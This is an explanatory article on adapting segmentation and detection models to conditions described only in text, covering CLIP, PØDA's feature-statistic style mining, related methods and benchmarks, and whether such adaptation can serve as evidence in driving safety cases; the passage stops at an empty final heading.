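# Adapting vision models to conditions described only in words, and whether this supports safety assurance

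## Domain shift, image-text models and the terms of a safety claim

Zero-shot domain adaptation means adapting a trained machine-learning model to conditions for which the developer has no examples. In the text-guided form, the developer uses a short description, such as "driving in snow", and a second model that relates text to images. Developers do this because vision models commonly fail when conditions change. A model that labels clear daytime photographs well may do badly at night or in a sandstorm, and photographs of some such conditions are hard to get.

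Fahes, Vu and colleagues (2022) give a typical case of domain shift in *PØDA*. They trained a model on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in fair weather, to assign every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person. The model scored 66.82 out of 100 on Cityscapes' own validation images, as reported in the extended paper, *Domain Adaptation with a Single Vision-Language Embedding* (Fahes, Vu and colleagues, 2024). The same model, unchanged, scored 18.31 on night photographs from another collection, ACDC.

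The model had a backbone, the layers that turn a picture into numerical features, and a classifier that turns those features into labels. The backbone came from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The team froze the backbone, meaning they kept its weights fixed, which itself helps on unfamiliar images. This is a source-only model, one trained on one set of conditions and not adapted to any other. Researchers compare adaptation methods against such models.

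These are 2022 scores on a fairly small network. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) surveys the neighbouring field of domain generalization, where developers train a model to cope with unseen conditions without naming a particular one. It describes a shift towards methods built on foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on broad data, and reports that these have significantly influenced performance. So 18.31 shows how large the problem can be, but not the best score now possible at night.

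### Two tasks and their scores

Semantic segmentation means labelling every pixel in an image. Object detection is a coarser task, in which the model draws a box around each object and names it.

The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, give the formula for one class:

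IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of pixels of the class that the model labelled correctly, FP (false positives) is the number of pixels it wrongly assigned to the class, and FN (false negatives) is the number of pixels of the class that it missed. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes, times 100.

In a toy image of 20 pixels, 16 show road and 4 show a pedestrian. The model labels 15 of the road pixels correctly and one as pedestrian. It labels two of the pedestrian pixels correctly and the other two as road.

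| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 15 | 2 | 1 | 15/18 = 83.3% |
| Pedestrian | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/5 = 40.0% |

The mIoU is 61.7, although the model labelled 17 of the 20 pixels (85%) correctly. If it had labelled the whole image as road, it would still have got 80% of the pixels right, but the two IoU values would be 80 and 0, and the mIoU would be 40. Ignoring a rare class therefore lowers mIoU much more than it lowers pixel accuracy.

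The mIoU is calculated from pixel counts over the whole test set, so a pedestrian whom the model misses entirely in one image barely affects the score. Cordts and colleagues also warn that the measure favours objects covering a large area of the image, and they proposed a second score that gives more weight to the pixels of small objects. Fahes and colleagues report the ordinary mIoU.

Cordts and colleagues scored a baseline that ignores the image and gives each pixel position its most frequent label from the training set. It reached roughly 10 on Cityscapes. The comparison with the night result on ACDC is loose because the images differ, but a model that scores 18.31 has lost most of its daytime ability.

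The usual score for detection is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box by more than a set threshold. The evaluator ranks the predictions by the model's confidence, then works down the list and computes precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found) at each point. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. mAP and mIoU measure different things, so their values are not comparable.

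### Domains and kinds of shift

In machine learning, a domain is roughly a set of conditions from which data come. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) defines it formally as data sampled from a joint distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. For segmentation, x is an image, y is its correct labelling, and the distribution gives the probability of each pair. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) adds the sets of possible inputs and outputs to the definition, and counts two domains as different if they differ in either set or in the distribution. The source domain supplies the labelled training images, and the target domain is where the model is meant to work.

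The definition matters because a model's error depends on it. Kouw and Loog write the risk of a model h as an expected loss:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

Here ℓ is the loss from predicting h(x) when the truth is y, and the expectation is over the domain's distribution, so the risk of h depends on that distribution. In practice, developers don't know the distribution, so they average the loss over a labelled sample. With more samples, this average converges to the true risk in the domain the samples came from. Ten thousand more daytime images would give a more precise estimate of the daytime error but wouldn't improve the estimate of the error at night.

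Since P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x), a domain can change in more than one way. The thesis *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes three:

- Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the images themselves. The same street is darker and the headlights glare.
- Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of the labels. Fewer pedestrians are out at three in the morning.
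- Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the label that a given image should get. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, describe it as a difference in how labels depend on features. If one team of annotators labels a snow-covered verge as terrain and another labels it as sidewalk, the same pixels have two right answers.

Under covariate shift, a good model can fail even though every image keeps its correct label. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* explains that the stable relation between image and label may hold only for some of the image's features. Other features correlate with the label by accident in the source domain. For example, a model trained on daytime images might come to rely on the dark shadow under a car, which is missing at night even when the car is there.

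### The recurring datasets

Cityscapes is the usual source domain for segmentation. Cordts and colleagues recorded it from a moving vehicle over several months in 50 cities, most of them German. Annotators labelled 5,000 images finely, spending more than an hour and a half on each, and 20,000 more coarsely. The fine set has 2,975 training, 500 validation and 1,525 test images, and evaluation uses 19 classes. The team avoided heavy rain and snow because they thought such weather needed its own datasets. Even within this fair-weather collection, a network they trained scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, which they attributed to the softer light of cloudy autumn days.

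The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC) is the usual test for bad weather and darkness. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) selected its 4,006 images from recordings they made in Switzerland, with 1,000 each of fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 of night. Each recording has only one of these conditions, so ACDC contains no rainy nights, and the team kept only stretches where the condition was intense. The validation set has 100 images per condition, except for night, which has 106, and the score of 18.31 was measured on those 106 images.

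Labelling such images is hard because parts of them are unreadable even to people. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore drove every route again by day in clear weather, and used GPS to match each adverse image with a clear one of the same place. An annotator first labelled only what was certain in the adverse image, then used the clear image and the surrounding video to fill in and correct the rest. Pixels that were still unclear do not count towards any score. The work took 3.3 hours per image on average, so producing test data for a new condition takes more than a few photographs of it.

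"Day to night" also does not fully describe the move from Cityscapes to ACDC, because the recording set-ups differ. Cityscapes used an automotive-grade camera behind the windshield, in cities. ACDC used a consumer GoPro, mounted in front of the windshield for night recordings, and covered highways and countryside as well as towns. The country also differs. Some part of the fall from 66.82 to 18.31 must come from these differences rather than from darkness, but the two scores alone don't show how much.

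Richter, Vineet and colleagues built the GTA5 dataset for *Playing for Data* (2016). They took 25,000 images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V by intercepting the commands that the game sends to the graphics hardware. The commands reveal which shape, surface texture and shading program produced each pixel, so an annotator who labels one patch also labels every other patch in the collection that shares all three. Labelling took 49 hours, or about seven seconds per image, while tracing outlines by hand would have taken at least 12 person-years. Researchers use GTA5 to study how to adapt models from synthetic images to real ones, and sometimes the reverse.

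The usual benchmark for detection is the Diverse Weather Dataset, which covers the five weather conditions used in *Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene via Cyclic-Disentangled Self-Distillation* (Wu and Deng, 2022) to test detectors trained on a single domain. Much of it comes from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. *Style-Hallucinated Dual Consistency Learning* (2022) gives the benchmark's size as 19,395 training and 8,313 test images of sunny days, 26,158 images of clear nights, 3,501 of rain at dusk, 2,494 of rain at night and 3,775 of daytime fog. *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026) lists seven classes, including car, person and rider, and gives somewhat different counts for some of the splits, so scores from different papers may not be based on exactly the same images.

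Researchers made the rain in this dataset by rendering it onto dry BDD100K images. Some of the foggy images are also synthetic, made by adding computed fog to Cityscapes scenes. A method that does well on the rainy splits can handle rain as one program renders it, but this is weaker evidence about its performance on real wet roads than a gain on ACDC would be.

### How CLIP connects a sentence to an image

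*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, OpenAI searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each query.

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and both encoders use the same vector space. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

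Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. The encoders embed all N images and all N texts, and the program computes the similarity of every image with every text. Of these N × N combinations only N are real pairs. Write s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and text j, multiplied by a scale factor that is also learned in training. The loss for image i is then

−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

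The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text among all those in the batch. If there are two texts, and the right one scores 2 and the wrong one 0, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The same calculation also runs from each text to all the images, and the final loss is the average of the two directions. Training adjusts the encoders to lower this loss, which pulls real pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Methods that learn from such comparisons are called contrastive. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step involves over a billion image-text combinations.

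An earlier attempt to predict the exact words of each caption was much slower, because many different texts can accompany the same picture. Matching whole texts to whole images was easier and was still enough to train the encoders.

People who caption photographs often mention the light or the weather. To match these captions to their pictures, the encoders have to represent night and snow in their vectors, as well as cars and streets. A developer can then embed a new sentence, "driving at night", and get a point that lies nearer to night-time driving scenes than to most other pictures. Radford and colleagues used this property of their model, CLIP, to classify images from class names alone. On ImageNet, a standard photograph benchmark, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on. In domain adaptation,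 the developer can instead use the sentence's embedding as a target and push the features of daytime images towards it.

The sentence describes the condition only coarsely, though. Its embedding is one vector for a whole scene and contains no pixel labels. Fahes and colleagues note that image and text representations do not map one-to-one. A lit city avenue and an unlit country road both fit "driving at night", but one may be much harder for a model to segment than the other.

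### Operational design domains and safety cases

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system's developers intend it to operate safely. For an automated car, these might be motorways in daylight, with no more than light rain, below a certain speed. An ODD lists permitted conditions without giving their probabilities, so it is not a domain in the statistical sense. A single entry such as "snow" covers many distributions of images, depending on the camera, the country and how recently the road was ploughed. Like the prompt that describes a target domain to CLIP, an ODD describes conditions in words without specifying which images the system will receive.

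A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its stated conditions. Its top-level claim covers the whole system, for instance that the car is acceptably safe throughout its ODD. Narrower claims are together meant to establish this, such as that the cameras and software detect pedestrians in snow early enough for the car to brake. Each narrower claim needs evidence, which for a perception model has usually meant results on labelled images of the condition. *A-BDD* (2024), which presents a version of BDD100K with artificial weather and lighting, notes that existing image augmentations (altered copies of training images) often lack solid evidence that they close performance gaps in the real world or that they can form part of a safety argument. This is directly relevant to the text-guided adaptation of Fahes and colleagues, which is also augmentation,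 applied to features instead of pixels.

A developer who wants to add snow to an ODD has so far needed images of snow both to train the model and to test it. Even if a sentence could replace the training images, that would not settle whether anything could replace the test images as evidence. Fahes and colleagues could report a score for night because Sakaridis and colleagues had photographed and labelled night scenes. Fahes and colleagues had no labelled test set for sandstorms or fire, which they give as reasons for wanting such a method, and they show only example pictures of these conditions.

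## What "without target data" means

In *A Unified Perspective on Multi-Domain and Multi-Task Learning*, Yang and Hospedales (2014) defined zero-shot domain adaptation as a distinct problem, that of building a model for an unseen domain from only a description of it, with data of any kind. One of their examples was a sound recogniser trained on several acoustic environments and microphones that should then work for a new combination of environment and microphone. They also noted that an earlier report with "zero-shot domain adaptation" in its title had used unlabelled data from the target domain. Authors still use the term loosely, so it helps to define the problem by what the developer has.

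The developer has labelled images from the source distribution P_S and some side information z about the target distribution P_T, but no samples from P_T. The developer wants a model h with low risk R_T(h) in the target domain.

Adapting a model without target images still requires side information that depends on the target. A training procedure that receives only source data returns the same model whether the car will drive in snow or in a desert. That model may be robust, but it isn't adapted to any particular target.

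### Neighbouring settings

| Setting | What the developer has from the target domain |
|---|---|
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Many images without labels |
| One-shot unsupervised adaptation | One image without a label |
| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled images, often those that arrive during use |
| Domain generalization | Nothing, and no particular target in mind |
| Zero-shot domain adaptation | No images, but a description or other knowledge of the target |
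| Zero-shot classification | The names of new classes; the conditions need not be new |

In *COLA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of test-time adaptation. In the source-free kind, the developer adapts the model to a whole unlabelled target dataset without access to the source data. In the online kind, the model changes as each new image arrives. A car with online adaptation needs no pictures of snow in advance, but it starts down its first snowy road with a model not yet adapted to snow, and those first seconds matter for safety.

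The boundary with zero-shot adaptation is not sharp either. AdaBN replaces the feature averages stored during training with averages computed on target images. In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) accept it as zero-shot if it uses only the current batch of images, though it then needs large batches with all classes evenly represented.

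Zero-shot classification is a different problem from zero-shot adaptation. When CLIP sorts photographs using only the class names, the classes are new to the classifier, but the photographs may be ordinary. In adaptation, the classes (road, car, person) stay the same and the conditions change. Some researchers combine the two. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning*, aim to recognise unseen classes in unseen domains without any source images. Their method also adjusts its prompt on each unlabelled test image, so it counts as test-time adaptation too. Readers therefore can't tell from "zero-shot" in a title which images a method used.

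Methods also differ in what they use as z. Three older kinds of z, none of which depends on CLIP, show what such knowledge can and cannot do.

### Images of something else

A developer who has no target-domain pictures of the subject of interest can use target-domain pictures of other things instead. *Zero-shot domain adaptation based on dual-level mix and contrast* (2024) includes this in its definition, in which the developer has labelled data from both domains for an irrelevant task but only from the source domain for the task of interest.

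Peng, Wu and Ernst (2017), in *Zero-Shot Deep Domain Adaptation*, worked with this kind of data. In their simplest experiment the source domain was MNIST, a collection of grey handwritten digits, and the target was MNIST-M, the same kind of digits blended with patches of coloured photographs. They used no coloured digits for training. What they had was pictures of clothing in both forms, grey and coloured. The method has three steps:

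1. Train a network on the coloured clothing and freeze it. Then train a second network on the grey clothing, so that its output for each grey garment matches the frozen network's output for the coloured version of the same garment.
2. Put a classifier on top of the grey network and train both on labelled grey digits, with a penalty that keeps the grey network's outputs close to those of the colour network.
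3. At test time, feed coloured digits to the colour network and pass its output to the classifier.

A classifier trained only on grey digits got 39.04% of the coloured digits right. Accuracy rose to 73.15% when the irrelevant data was clothing, and to 94.84% when it was handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset, which look more like digits. A classifier trained directly on coloured digits reached 97.33%.

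These results are impressive, but the experiment favours the method because the same blending procedure produced all the coloured images. Peng and colleagues assume that the relation between the two domains is similar for relevant and irrelevant content. They also tried a harder case, recognising ten types of indoor scene in colour photographs after training on labelled depth images. Accuracy rose from 31.58% to 43.16%, compared with 63.68% for a network trained on labelled colour photographs, so the method closed a little over a third of the gap.

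For driving, the equivalent would be paired day and night photographs of parks or living rooms. That might save a lot of labelling, but to cover sandstorms, someone would still have to photograph a scene during one and again in clear air. Because the method uses images from the target domain, it isn't zero-shot by the definition at the start of this section.

### Numbers that describe a domain

Yang and Hospedales avoided target images by describing each domain with a list of attributes. Their model turns the input x into a vector f(x) and the domain's description z into a vector g(z), and its prediction is the product f(x)·g(z). The description therefore sets the weights of the predictor. For example, if the training data cover one microphone in two rooms and a second microphone in only one of them, the model can build a predictor for the second microphone in the other room.

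The test used exam grades from 23 schools with three year groups each, leaving out one of the 69 groups at a time. The root-mean-square error on the missing group was 10.19, compared with 10.35 for a single model fitted to all the other groups with the description added as ordinary input. When the group's own data were in the training set, the error was 9.37. Using the description this way therefore reduced the error, but by much less than including the group's own data did.

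In a second paper, *Zero-Shot Domain Adaptation via Kernel Regression on the Grassmannian*, Yang and Hospedales (2015) moved to images and to descriptions on continuous scales. They degraded product photographs in 31 categories with three levels of blur and three of darkness, which gave nine domains, each described by two numbers. For example, images in the domain [10, 2] were blurred with a filter of size 10, and their pixel values were divided by 2.

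They summarised each domain by a subspace P, the 512 directions in which its image features vary most. For a domain nobody has sampled, the method predicts the subspace from those of the sampled domains by minimising

Σᵢ wᵢ d²(P, Pᵢ)

where d is a distance between subspaces and the weight wᵢ is larger the closer domain i's description is to the new one. The result is a kind of weighted average. An ordinary average won't do, because the sum of two such subspaces is generally not a subspace of the same kind. An existing adaptation method then uses the predicted subspace to align the source data with the target.

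With [10, 2] as the target, average accuracy over the eight possible sources rose from 67.88% to 70.29%. A classifier trained on [10, 2] itself reached 72.94%. Accuracy also rose for each of the other eight target domains, by two to about 4.5 points.

The domain [10, 2] lies in the middle of the grid, with sampled domains on all sides. Yang and Hospedales say their method is weak at extrapolation, which here means predicting for descriptions outside the sampled range. They also assume that the description is known and accurate. The method would suit a developer who has fog images at visibilities of 50 and 200 metres and wants a model for 100. But no setting of blur and darkness amounts to a sandstorm, and a developer with no dusty images has nothing to interpolate between.

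A prompt is also a description of a domain, and it can name things that don't fall on any scale the developer has measured. The method still needs a link between description and appearance. Yang and Hospedales learned this link from eight sampled domains, while Fahes and colleagues use the one CLIP has already learned.

### The physics of light

Physics can supply the link without any examples, if the change is one that physics describes. Lengyel and colleagues did this for the change from day to night. They started from a standard model of how surfaces reflect light. For a matte surface it reduces to

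E = e · R

where E is the light that reaches the camera from a point, e is the light that falls on that point, and R is the reflectivity of the material there. A network that has to recognise kerbs and cars needs R, while nightfall changes e.

To get rid of e, take the rate at which brightness changes across the image, Eₓ, and divide it by the brightness itself. If the same light falls everywhere, then Eₓ = e · Rₓ, and

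Eₓ / E = (e · Rₓ) / (e · R) = Rₓ / R

Dividing a difference in brightness by the brightness of one of the surfaces cancels out the light level. Suppose a kerb has brightness 100 by day and the road beside it has 80. At a tenth of the light, they have 10 and 8. The difference drops from 20 to 2, so an edge detector that works on differences may miss the kerb at night, but the difference divided by the kerb's brightness stays at 0.2.

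Lengyel and colleagues built this calculation into CIConv, the first layer of a neural network. CIConv turns each image into a map of these normalised edges for the rest of the network to use. It learns only the scale at which to look for edges. A fine scale keeps detail but also picks up noise. They trained on daytime images alone. On a set of ten kinds of everyday object, accuracy at night rose from 48.31% to 59.67%, and accuracy by day rose by about one point. For segmentation, they trained on Cityscapes and tested on two sets of night-time street images. The mIoU rose from 34.1 to 41.6 on Nighttime Driving, which has 50 test images, and from 30.6 to 34.5 on Dark Zurich, which has 151. Fahes and colleagues cite the Dark Zurich result when they compare different kinds of prior knowledge, but point out that the network was deeper than theirs, so the scores can't be compared directly.

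Lengyel and colleagues also listed published scores for methods that had used unlabelled night images. On Dark Zurich, four of the six scored lower than CIConv, between 29.7 and 32.1, and the other two scored about eight points higher than CIConv, at 42.0 and 42.5. The methods differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it seems that a good assumption can help more than real images used badly, though the best methods using real images were well ahead.

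The layer relies on assumptions that are false for most streets: one uniform light source, matte surfaces and no transparent materials. A street at night has headlights, lamps and wet tarmac. Lengyel and colleagues acknowledge this and observe that the network still benefits from the layer. The layer also discards useful colour information. A larger limitation is that the method handles only lighting. Falling snow hides objects and covers the road, and dividing by brightness doesn't recover them.

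### What CLIP has already seen

A developer may have no images of a condition, such as snow, while relying on a model that has learned from thousands. CLIP learned what snow looks like from other people's captioned photographs, and so did the image generators that some developers use to make training images from a text description.

Fahes and colleagues consider the objection that one could collect pictures from the internet and use unsupervised adaptation. They reply that industry limits or forbids the use of public data. This is a fair practical reason, but it concerns permission to use the images, not whether they exist. A company that bars web photographs from its training set but builds on CLIP's weights still uses web photographs indirectly, because CLIP was trained on them.

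Whether this matters depends on whether CLIP can handle kinds of image absent from its training data. If it can, success at night is some evidence about conditions absent from the web; otherwise it is little evidence. Two studies by overlapping teams in Tübingen bear on this question, and at first sight their results seem to conflict.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, asked whether CLIP does well on unusual test images because its training set contains near copies of them. They used LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web, and tested on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the object classes in ImageNet. CLIP was more accurate on drawings that closely resembled images in LAION. It classified about 35% of the drawings correctly when nothing in LAION was very close to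 them, and up to 69% when LAION contained a duplicate.

A correlation like this could arise because common drawings are easier, so the team removed images and retrained. For each test drawing, they found the closest image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was closer to the drawing than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images, and accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.21% to 44.78%. They would have expected roughly 14% from a model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Near copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

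But the team had removed only the close matches. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed sketches of dogs, but sketches of cats could remain. They acknowledged this and left open whether CLIP can recognise a sketched dog by combining sketches of cats with photographs of dogs.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, later removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, with thresholds strict enough that 98% of the images assigned to a category belonged there. At least 7.9% of the LAION images, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The training set from the 2023 experiment, which was meant to exclude near copies,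 still contained some 12 million renditions.

Next they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only. It did markedly worse on renditions, and they concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" (OOD means out-of-domain). The images were selected with 98% precision, so around a million may not be natural. Any renditions among those would tend to help the model on the test, so their presence doesn't weaken the conclusion.

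The two findings are compatible. CLIP doesn't need a near copy of the test image in its training data, but much of its performance depends on training on other images in the same style. If the same holds for driving, CLIP could represent a night street absent from its training data because it was trained on pictures of many other things at night, and it would do much worse on a condition with no pictures on the web.

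That step is an extrapolation, because both studies measured how well CLIP names objects, mostly in artistic renditions. Neither tested weather or pixel-level labelling. The 2024 study sorted images by whether they keep fine texture, so most photographs of snow or night streets would count as natural and stay in the training set. A direct test would be to delete all snowy pictures from LAION, retrain CLIP and adapt a segmentation model with the prompt "driving in snow". Some pictures would be hard to classify, such as a photograph of a sunny valley with white peaks behind it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised a similar question in 2023 when they wondered whether a tattoo counts as a sketch.

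### Four grades of "unsampled"

A claim that a method needs no target data can mean any of four things:

- No labels. The developer has images of the condition but nobody has annotated them. This is the setting of unsupervised adaptation.
- No developer images. The developer has no pictures of the condition to train on, labelled or not. This is what Fahes and colleagues mean by zero-shot.
- None in pretraining. The models the developer builds on, such as CLIP or an image generator, haven't seen the condition either.
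- None for testing. There are no labelled images with which to measure how well the adapted model works.

With each of the first three grades, the developer knows less about the condition during training. The last grade concerns evidence and can apply alongside any of the others. For the purposes of a safety claim, a condition is unsampled when the developer has no images of it for training or testing.

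| | Night | Sandstorm | New sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training images | Available | Rare or none | None |
| Images in the developer's hands | Easy to collect | Usually none | None |
| Images in pretraining data | Almost certainly many | Very probably some | None of this fault |
| Labelled test images | ACDC, Dark Zurich | None in the work of Fahes and colleagues | None until someone reproduces the fault |

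Night is the easiest case in every row. Researchers who adapt a model to night without night images are holding back data they could have used. This is sensible in an experiment because they can then check the result, but it also means the measured gains come from a condition well covered by CLIP's training.

The developer may have no images of sandstorms, but people post pictures of them online, so CLIP has very probably learned something about what they look like. Adaptation to sandstorms may well work, but nobody can measure how well without labelled test images.

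Prompts are less useful for a new sensor fault. Suppose a new camera model produces a pattern of coloured bands when its housing overheats. No web page shows this fault with a caption. CLIP returns an embedding for any text, so a developer can enter "a photo with coloured bands", but the embedding will reflect flags, rainbows and broken televisions. Nobody can write a prompt for the fault until someone has noticed it, and an engineer who knows about it can heat a camera on a bench and record as many images as needed, so the developer no longer depends on the prompt.

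## Adapting a model's features to a sentence

A vision network processes an image in layers. Early layers pick up local patterns such as edges and textures, and later layers represent objects and whole scenes. The numbers a layer outputs are its features. A developer who has no pictures of snow can alter the features of clear-weather pictures to resemble those the network would compute from a snowy street, then use the altered features as training examples. The methods in this section use CLIP's text embeddings to guide the alteration. They differ mainly in which layer's features they alter and how freely they can alter them.

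### Shifting the embedding of a whole image

*Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains* (Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) presents LADS (latent augmentation using domain descriptions), a classification method that alters CLIP's final output, the single vector for a whole image. In one test, the model is trained on photographs of 200 bird species and should also recognise paintings of them. The developer has no paintings, only the phrases "a photo of a [species] bird" and "a painting of a [species] bird".

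LADS first trains a small augmentation network f. It takes the embedding I(x) of a photograph and returns a new embedding f(I(x)), which should resemble the embedding of a painting of the same bird. Two losses guide the training. For an image x of species y, the domain-alignment loss is

1 − cos[ f(I(x)) − I(x), T(painting, y) − T(photo, y) ]

where T(painting, y) is the text embedding of, say, "a painting of a puffin bird". The difference between the two text embeddings is the direction in which the sentence moves when "photo" becomes "painting". The loss is 0 if the image embedding moves in exactly that direction, however far it moves. This assumes that a change of domain has the same direction for images as for text.

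The alignment loss doesn't measure whether the new embedding still represents a puffin. Dunlap and colleagues found that training with this loss alone removed class information and made the new embeddings too similar to each other, so they added a class-consistency loss. It has the same form as CLIP's training loss but compares the new embedding with class names instead of captions. The total loss is α times the alignment loss plus (1 − α) times the consistency loss, with α usually set to 0.5. Finally, they train a linear classifier on the original and new embeddings together.

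An ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings classified 64.33% of the paintings correctly, and LADS classified 66.18% correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.25 over five training runs. Accuracy on photographs was nearly the same, at 85.91% for the linear classifier and 86.14% for LADS. Part of the gain on paintings may be possible without LADS, because a linear classifier initialized with CLIP's text embeddings reached 65.05%. On DomainNet, with sketches for training and clip art, paintings and photographs for testing, LADS had the best average over old and new domains, but CLIP without further training did better on the new domains alone.

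To check where the embeddings end up, Dunlap and colleagues also took 1,000 of those used for training on DomainNet, both original and altered, and found the nearest real test image to each. This image belonged to the intended domain in 85% of cases and to the right class in 87%. They advise against using LADS if CLIP by itself is very poor at recognising the domains or classes. This is sensible, but running the check and following the advice both require some real images of the new domain.

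Sakurai, Ishii and colleagues (2024), in *LARE*, criticise LADS for producing only one new embedding per image in the single domain each prompt describes, although real paintings or snowy days vary widely. Their network instead turns each image embedding into a box, defined by two opposite corners. One loss pushes the corners apart, and a class-consistency loss on both corners and the centre keeps the box from spreading into other classes. Training then uses random points from inside the box. The reported accuracy gain over earlier methods, including LADS, is up to 1.3%.

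LARE gains this variety by doing without a description of the target. Its only text input is the class name in a phrase such as "a photo of a [label]", so only the class limits the directions in which the box grows. LARE is therefore domain generalization by the definitions used so far.

### Changing the statistics of a feature channel

LADS can't be applied directly to segmentation, because CLIP's final embedding no longer contains the locations of things in the image. PØDA, the method of Fahes and colleagues, instead works on the output of the network's first group of layers. For a training crop of 768 × 768 pixels, this output consists of 256 channels, each a grid of 192 × 192 numbers. Roughly, each channel shows how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image.

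The method builds on adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie introduced in 2017 to transfer the style of one picture to another. AdaIN treats the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each channel as the picture's style, and the pattern of high and low values within the channel as its content. To give source features f_s the style of target features f_t, it computes for each channel

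AdaIN(f_s, f_t) = σ(f_t) · (f_s − μ(f_s)) / σ(f_s) + μ(f_t)

The fraction removes the source style by shifting the channel to mean 0 and scaling it to standard deviation 1. The rest of the formula applies the target style.

Without a target image, μ(f_t) and σ(f_t) are unknown. Fahes and colleagues replace them with free variables μ and σ and call the result prompt-driven instance normalization (PIN):

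PIN(f_s, μ, σ) = σ · (f_s − μ(f_s)) / σ(f_s) + μ

Suppose a channel has four positions, with values 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. Let the new mean be 2 and the new standard deviation be half the old one.

| Original value | Minus old mean | Times one half | Plus new mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
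| 7 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The values are lower and closer together, as one might expect if a scene gets darker and loses contrast. Their order is the same, as it would be for any positive σ. The strongest response is therefore still at the same position, so a car should still be where its label puts it.

A style has two numbers per channel, or 512 in total, which control about 9.4 million feature values. Having so few controls makes it hard to destroy the content of a scene by accident. It also limits what a style can express, because PIN rescales a channel in the same way at every position, including both road and sky.

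### Finding the statistics that match a sentence

PØDA has to find values of μ and σ that make daytime features look like night to CLIP. Fahes and colleagues call this style mining. For each source image it runs as follows:

1. Pass the image through the first layers of CLIP's image encoder to get the features f_s. Set μ and σ to the image's own channel statistics, so that at first PIN changes nothing.
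2. Apply PIN with the current μ and σ.
3. Pass the result through the remaining layers to get a CLIP embedding, f̄.
4. Compare it with t, the text embedding of the prompt, by computing the loss 1 − (f̄ · t) / (‖f̄‖ ‖t‖). This is 1 minus their cosine similarity.
5. Work out how the loss would change with each of the 512 numbers, and adjust the numbers a little to lower it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 100 adjustments, then store the final μ and σ as one target style.

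CLIP's weights don't change in this process. PØDA produces one version of "driving at night" from each of the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, which provides the variety that Sakurai and colleagues find lacking in LADS. In a later paper, Fahes and colleagues report that producing the whole collection takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

The adapted model's performance depends heavily on the starting values of μ and σ. With a starting mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, the model scored 8.59 at night, less than half the source-only score of 18.31. With random starting values, it scored 6.80. The loss rewards only agreement with the prompt, and apparently many settings of μ and σ agree with it while ruining the scene. Starting from the real statistics of a street keeps the search close to features that still represent that street.

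The number of adjustment steps matters for a similar reason. The night score improved up to about 80 to 100 steps and then declined. Fahes and colleagues attributed the decline to over-stylization, a term from work on image style transfer. The loss doesn't measure whether the content is preserved, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop. Without labelled test images, they would have to assume that 100 steps also suits the new condition.

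### Retraining the classifier with the old labels

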